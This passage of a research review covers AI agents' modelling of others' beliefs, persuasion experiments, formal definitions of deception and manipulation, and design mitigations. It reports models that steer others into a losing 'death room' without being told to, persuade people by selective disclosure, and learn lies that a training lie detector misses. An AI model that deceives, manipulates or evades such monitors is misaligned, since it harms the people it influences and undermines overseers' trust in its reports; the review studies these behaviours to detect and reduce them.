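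The test covers only some of what an agent needs to influence others. The model doesn't have to estimate what the characters believe at the start, because everyone begins in the same room. The characters change their beliefs by a simple rule, which the instructions for human participants explain. They never refuse to move or wonder why someone has sent them away. The researchers also tell the model which beliefs to produce, whereas Zhao's police agent had to learn from reward that lowering the thief's suspicion would help it. GPT-5's score is therefore good evidence that it can plan a sequence of observations for a passive observer, but the score doesn't show when a model would choose to do so.

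### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

Moore, Cooper and colleagues study a harder problem, in which an agent may have to find out what its target knows and wants before trying to influence it. They call the ability to plan such interventions a planning theory of mind. They introduced their game, MindGames, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) and extended it in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026).

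A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the proposal the persuader wants, while learning the other two would lead it to choose one the persuader doesn't want.

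In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety, which it dislikes. If the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and public trust, the target chooses B. Revealing everything therefore loses the game. A persuader that makes n disclosures at random, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

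$$P_{\text{win}}=\left(\frac79\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\frac67\right)^n+\left(\frac57\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then including both useful ones. The best result is 7.5%, with six disclosures.

In the first experiment, the target is a program that answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and only relevant facts can change its choice. In the second, people play the target using values the researchers assign them, and in the third they use their own. The persuader either sees the target's knowledge and values or has to discover them in conversation. The table shows the percentage of times the target chose the persuader's proposal. The model was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

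| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| Program | Humans | 29 | 22 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 34 | 35 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43 | 94 |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 did well when it could see what the program knew and wanted, and no better than chance when it couldn't. An earlier model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern. When this information was hidden, humans asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the program knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts. The model asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, more than the program lacked. Moore and colleagues think that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive messages, not on a causal model of the target's mind. They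 acknowledge that trouble with long plans or with such an unhelpful conversation partner could also explain the result.

Yet o3 persuaded real people about half the time even when their minds were hidden. The researchers calculated that in the same conversations with people playing assigned values, o3 would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. o3 evidently didn't need to find the two decisive facts to persuade people. They often volunteered what they wanted, and some may have changed how much they cared about an issue.

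Persuasion didn't necessarily leave people worse off. In the experiment with assigned values, people's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and were better 19% of the time. When two proposals looked equally good, people could choose the one the persuader wanted, while the program always kept its first choice.

The results with people are less precise than those with the program. The 94% comes from only 18 games. When the target's mind was hidden, o3's advantage over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment. The researchers also excluded many games in which the target's initial choice didn't fit its values.

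GPT-5 did not play the version with a hidden mind in these studies, so its success at moving characters between rooms doesn't show that it could overcome o3's difficulty. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) studies GPT-5 as a persuader of real people, in 255 four-turn conversations, each about a single proposition. Participants reported their beliefs before, during and after the conversation. These reports are the closest people can come to supplying the belief labels that Zhao read from a simulated thief.

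### Results from newer models

Some tests from 2026 measure whether models act on beliefs when working with others. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a simulated house, where each has private information and can send only a few messages. An agent may have to tell a partner in another room something the partner needs to know. The researchers first check that agents can complete each task when everyone has all the information, so that failures are more likely to come from mishandling what others know than from trouble moving objects.

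On the harder tasks, seven models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what their partners knew. None completed any task in all three attempts, and the best model succeeded in 6.7% of its attempts. In most of the failures the researchers examined, agents withheld useful information, ignored what a partner could do, or used their messages badly.

These scores partly reflect how Juneja and colleagues built the test. They used an automated system to write the harder tasks and gave it example tasks, 90% of which current models had failed. On the easier set, two Gemini models completed 39% and 43% of attempts but answered only 28% of belief questions correctly, so acting was not always harder than answering questions about beliefs, as with GPT-5 in the room-moving tasks.

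By October 2026, commercial models scored close to the maximum on some tests of this kind. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), they completed 37 to 40 of the 40 episodes. But Gemini sometimes made the wrong choice even when it had listed every relevant belief correctly, and smaller models often made the right choice despite getting some beliefs wrong.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested eight models from 2026 without telling them which beliefs to produce in others. Four agents, each run by a different model, have to choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent knows which is which, and the others don't know that anyone does. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to commit to a room.

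An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents who share one score 1 each, and larger groups score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. If everyone avoids it, at least two agents have to share a food room, so the best possible scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1. If one agent enters it, the other three can each have a food room alone and score 2. The informed agent can avoid the risk of sharing by letting another agent enter the death room by mistake, although the group's best total then falls from 6 to 5.

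The models had no instruction to deceive, but Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception includes staying silent, and Grok 4.6 mostly withheld the information or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room. Opus 5 and Fable 5 usually went further and proposed the death room to another agent, in 90% and 82% of their games respectively.

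The rules gave these models payoffs but left the strategy to them, so they came closer than GPT-5 did in the room-moving tasks to discovering for themselves that a false belief would be useful. They may have worked out the advantage of misleading others, or repeated a familiar pattern from stories and games about betrayal. Casey and colleagues classified what the agents wrote and did, but that can't distinguish between these explanations.

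When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. An agent that predicts how others will interpret its messages has good reason to deceive less in this situation, because listeners who know that someone is informed can question a suspicious suggestion. The announcement might also have made the models treat the game as a test of honesty.

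Suspicion could also be harmful, because when an informed agent did give an honest warning, agents that challenged it entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't. Language models also have trouble telling when other models are deceiving them. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites results from WOLF, a test based on the hidden-role game *Werewolf*, in which werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns. Other players were only about 52% accurate at judging whether statements were deceptive. The test relied on the speakers' own reports to determine which statements were deceptive, so errors in those reports could affect both figures.

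### Steering the beliefs of a group

Many agents can also try to influence a large group at once. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models let someone deliberately steer a population's beliefs by controlling how many agents join a discussion, what they argue and how often they post.

Their evidence comes from simulated online discussions. The 200 simulated people are themselves language models, with opinions based on the histories of Reddit users. The researchers added 80 agents that argued for the less popular side for 50 rounds, then compared the simulated people's final positions with those in discussions without the agents.

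| Position that the agents promoted | Support without the agents | Support with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

In He and colleagues' simulations, opinion moved most on capitalism, the topic with the strongest majority of the four. Without the agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of it. These figures don't support the researchers' suggestion that the agents have more influence where consensus is weaker.

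In further tests on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and an effect began to appear with 40. Eighty agents had little effect if they posted only every eighth round. When the researchers removed 80 agents after 10 rounds, opposition to abortion ended only 1 percentage point higher than it would have been without them. When they removed the agents after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. The researchers treat this as evidence that a shift can sustain itself, but the increase is less than half the 12.5 points in the main test, where the agents stayed to the end.

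These experiments show that some language models change their stated opinions when other language models argue with them, but not how much real people would change theirs. The agents had no model of anyone's beliefs. Each argued for a fixed position, and the researchers, rather than the agents, varied the settings. The experiments therefore test the effect of coordinated argument, not of planning around individual beliefs.

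The rest of the paper consists of proposals. He and colleagues suggest treating influence as a game in which the agents anticipate people's responses, and using data from online platforms to learn how opinions change across a whole population. Those data would come from posts, which show what people chose to write and not necessarily what they believe. They also propose looking for coordinated influence in the timing of posts, the connections between accounts and sudden shifts in group opinion, since individual messages may look human.

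## When influence is deception or manipulation, and what designers can do

A police agent that passes for a bystander and a robot that bends its path to reveal its target both choose actions to change someone's beliefs, but most people would call only the police agent deceptive. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) use a definition from philosophy, in which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They turn each part of the definition into a test of behaviour, so it can be applied without settling whether a machine really has beliefs or intentions.

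The tests use a structural causal game, which is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Its arrows show which of these affect others and what each player sees. An analyst can change one part of the diagram and work out what the players would then do.

### Tests for belief, intention and deception

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target who sees this decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller scores 2 if it avoids an attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats.

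An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would act differently if it knew the statement was false. The target leaves a defending signaller alone. It would do the same if it knew the signaller was strong, but would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore believes the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

An agent intends to cause an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway. For example, a weak signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and score 3 instead of 2 if the target were never going to attack.

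Deception requires that the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, that the target believes something false, and that the signaller does not believe it. A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. Yet the target's probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9 after it sees the defence, so the signaller has only kept the target from learning anything. By this definition, an agent that hides its type by behaving like the other type can deceive even an observer that applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

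Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the intention test in three steps. The first separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He would not have lit the fire if the money had been guaranteed, but he would have lit it if the car was going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends only to get the money. The second step covers people with several reasons, none of which is enough alone, by guaranteeing a set of outcomes together and looking for the smallest set that would change the decision. The third step limits intention to circumstances in which the action mattered. A spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If one submarine never receives the signal and sails there by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause it to go there.

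### Four cases

The table applies the three conditions to four kinds of influence, with accidents split into two forms.

| Case | Agent intends the observer's decision | Observer's belief is false | Agent shares the belief | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised police agent | Yes | Yes, while the thief runs from someone else | No | Yes |
| Legible robot | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer who hides a source's unreliability | Yes | Yes, about the report's reliability | No | Yes |
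| Honest signal distorted on the way | No | Yes | No | No |
| Umpire who misjudges a ball | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose Zhao's thief assigns a probability of 0.44 to the police agent being the police and 0.5 to a passer-by being the police. The thief runs from the passer-by, as it would if it knew that the police agent was harmless. If it knew the truth, it would run from the police agent instead. The thief therefore believes that the police agent is a passer-by. In the earlier worked example, a distant police agent retreated, but it would have approached if its actions could not change the thief's belief, so it retreated in order to change that belief.

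The legible robot also intends to influence its observer, since it would take the more efficient straight path if the observer already knew its target, but the belief it creates is true.

*An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) gives an example of withholding information. Aisha, an army officer, wants her colleagues out of the way so she can recover a hidden artefact. She tells her commander, Chinira, that an approaching squad includes a spirit, but leaves out that her source is unreliable. Chinira trusts Aisha's record, gives the report a probability of 15/16, and leaves to fetch a book with a ritual against spirits. If there is a spirit, Chinira believes nothing false about the squad. But if knowing about the source would have made her stay, she falsely believes that the report is reliable. Whether the test finds deception therefore depends on whether the tester asks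 about the squad or about the report's reliability.

Misleading someone by accident isn't deception. A submarine that honestly reports a minefield's position may mislead another submarine if the signal is noisy, but it doesn't intend the mistake. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in intends the player to accept the call, but also believes the ball was in.

### Where the tests are hard to run

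An experimenter can rerun a simulated thief with different knowledge, but can't put a person back in the same situation and tell them the truth. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions, and that a yes-or-no test of belief loses precision. By such a test, the thief believes that the police agent is a passer-by at a probability of 0.56, just as it would at 0.99. A thief with only one way to run has no belief about the stranger, because it would run that way whoever the stranger was. The signaller in the war game has seen its own type, but it defends either way, so by this test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

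Whether a trained agent seems to intend an influence can depend on whether it is retrained for the test. Zhao's agent never predicts which way the thief will run, so it would still retreat if someone guaranteed that direction during a game. This suggests that it doesn't intend to influence the direction. But if someone retrained it against a thief that never fled from it, it would probably learn to approach. Retraining fits the definition better, because the definition concerns what the agent would choose if it adapted to the changed game. *The Reasons that Agents Act* shows that behaviour matches an agent's own reasons if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain reward. A badly trained agent may fail to adapt for reasons unrelated to intention.

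Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turn the definition of deception into a program that checks the signaller's intention, both agents' beliefs and the truth for every combination of chance events. This works in their two one-move games, but 30 yes-or-no chance events would give more than a billion combinations.

Looser definitions of deception are easier to apply. *AI Deception* (2023) defines it as regular behaviour that tends to create false beliefs in users and results from optimising for something other than truth. Under this definition, researchers could classify a chatbot as deceptive if it misleads people because they reward flattery, without testing its intentions.

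### Manipulation without a false belief

Micah Carroll and colleagues find that accounts of manipulation depend on whether a system has an incentive to change someone, whether it does so intentionally, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. Under their own definition, which leaves out harm, a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent intentionally and covertly.

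*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives an example of a recommender whose reward alone doesn't rule out serving addictive content. The recommender earns 1 whenever a user watches something, and the user watches anything that is either to their taste or addictive, so both kinds of content earn the maximum reward. A user who watches addictive content need not believe anything false.

True statements can have a similar effect. In the *MindGames* experiments, a persuader could win by revealing two true facts and leaving out others that would have led the target to a different choice. If the target treats the missing facts as unknown, it believes nothing false. Under the behavioural test, the target would still count as having a false belief, because it acts as though the missing facts didn't matter. A clearer case is an estate agent who tries to rush a nervous customer by truthfully mentioning that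 another buyer is coming at noon, because the customer's belief is true by any test.

Whether the estate agent's remark is manipulation depends on the definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening someone's capacity to reason, and treats deception as a special case. By that definition, the remark is manipulative if its purpose is to stop the customer from thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion with influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, so the remark would be manipulative only if the customer didn't see its purpose. The prosecutor in the earlier persuasion example passes this second test because the judge understands the investigation, but might still fail a test based on harm for getting innocent defendants convicted.

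Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* argues that requiring manipulation to be covert is too strict, since clear cases often are not. For example, a person may know that a relative is using guilt to get their way. Defining manipulation as influence that weakens reasoning handles this case better, but a tester then has to decide what good reasoning would have looked like.

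*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises another objection, that accounts based on trickery fit people who use AI to manipulate but may miss manipulation that emerges from a system without anyone intending it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) replies that one can attribute intention to a system based on the aims of its designers, its users or the product, or look at foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. It concedes that this gets harder when a system acts independently of its designers. Another reply is to use the behavioural test of intention, which needs only the system's choices but has the practical problems already described.

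### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A designer can reward an agent for making its partners' beliefs more accurate. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a game where crewmates have to identify an imposter. The speaker's reward for each message depends on how it changes the other crewmates' ability to pick the right player. For example, if a message raises the average probability they assign to the true imposter from 0.3 to 0.5, the speaker is rewarded for the increase.

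The reward requires someone to know the truth, which is possible in a game but usually not in a political argument. It also covers only the beliefs the designer chose to measure, so an agent could earn it while misleading partners about everything else. Reversing its sign would train an imposter to mislead. Rewarding influence without regard to truth is riskier still because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a player can sway a vote without an accurate picture of the game.

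### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if good outcomes there are hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. During training, designers calculate the agent's reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. The agent can still affect that part, but gains nothing in training by doing so.

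In the first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The modified agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path, which makes the short way worthless, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short way.

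In a second test, with simulated recommender systems, the method slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if its side effects are harmless.

Deleting the belief term from Zhao's scoring rule would not fully remove the police agent's incentive to influence the thief's beliefs, because the agent also learns the value of each distance from games in which the thief reacts to those beliefs. Training would have to replace them with beliefs from a default, such as a random walk. The resulting agent would probably resemble the direct chaser, which caught the fast thief much less often.

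The method also removes the incentive for helpful influence. In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, it produced an honest signaller. In their second game, the signaller sees a number that the target has to guess. The signaller usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. With no path from its signal to the target's decision, the signaller learned nothing useful.

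Their alternative, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better one that passes the deception check. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs that safe starting policy and a check that is feasible to run.

### Training against measured deception

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how much a conversation increases the error in a listener's beliefs:

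$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here φ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, b₀ and b_n are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n remarks, and the double bars add up the errors. If a house has no garage and a seller raises a buyer's belief that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9, the error grows by 0.4. On 60 dialogues, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, compared with 0.74 for the best of four alternatives.

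They then trained a small language model to sell house viewings, with a penalty for this error. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Task reward | Belief error score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-billion-parameter model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 70-billion-parameter model told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Small model fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Small model trained with the penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

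The penalty cut the score by 78% but also reduced the task reward by a quarter. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved the score with almost no loss of reward. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means the listener's accuracy didn't change, so the standard model left buyers about as well informed as before, while the trained model left them much better informed.

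The measure can miss deception by omission because, although Abdulhai and colleagues' formal model includes omission, its listener updates only on what the speaker mentions. A seller who never mentions the garage leaves the buyer's belief about it at 0.5 and gets no penalty. The experiments also use a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs, so a speaker could learn to score well with that model without informing the buyer.

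In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) test a similar danger. They train a lie detector on a language model's internal activity and use it to help label examples for further training. An undetected lie scores 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share q of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3q on average, so lying should score higher than telling the truth only when the detector catches less than a third of lies.

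In fact, honesty broke down much sooner. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, a training method that lets the model try out its own answers produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. These models found lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of answers were lies. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, because it gave the model less chance to discover which lies the detector would miss. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped.

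Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies and a separate detector, kept out of training, to check for evasion. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and are unsure whether the approach would work for much larger models.

### Recording what the agent thinks others believe

Zhao's agent stores an explicit estimate of the thief's belief and a separate score for it, so a designer could log both. In the earlier example, approaching from far away scored 0.2 higher than retreating on distance, but retreating scored 0.54 higher on the thief's belief. An inspector would know from those figures why the agent retreated. They could also run a simple version of the intention test by holding the belief score constant and checking whether the agent's choice changed.

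Any single log entry could be wrong, since Zhao showed only that the estimates were accurate on average. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's network planned successfully with an incorrect model of the world, so an internal quantity can be useful even if its label is inaccurate. Many agents, including Lowe and colleagues', have no such log. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that an agent trained to keep its log looking innocent might learn to influence people in ways the log didn't show.

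Someone checking for manipulation can also look at the person being influenced. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses the shift in their beliefs to judge whether the warnings help.

### Whether to build models of other minds

Cooperation researchers build models of other agents because agents have to deal with unfamiliar partners. In 2026 experiments, Biswas and colleagues and Callaghan and colleagues both found benefits with human partners. *ℵ-IPOMDP* gives a defensive reason for building these models, since an agent needs some model of others to notice that one of them is exploiting it.

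Other sources emphasise the danger, although they discuss deception and manipulation generally, not models of minds in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that criminals could use AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions, that manipulative content could erode public trust, and that AI systems could use manipulation to escape human oversight. *AI Deception* (2025) argues that systems with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive when circumstances prompt it. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

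The *MindGames* results support the concern about mind models specifically, because o3 did far better against a program when it could see what the program knew and wanted. An agent that could infer this itself would be more dangerous. But o3 often persuaded real people without being shown what they knew or wanted, so refusing to build mind models would still leave much manipulation possible and would deprive cooperative agents of a useful tool.

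Designers might be able to keep some of the benefits without the full risk. An alarm for detecting deceivers needs models of ordinary behaviour, while a deceiver trying to avoid setting it off must also model the defender's suspicion. Zhang and colleagues likewise use separate rewards for reading others and for influencing them, so a developer could train only the first skill. Someone else could still take the resulting model and train it to influence people too.
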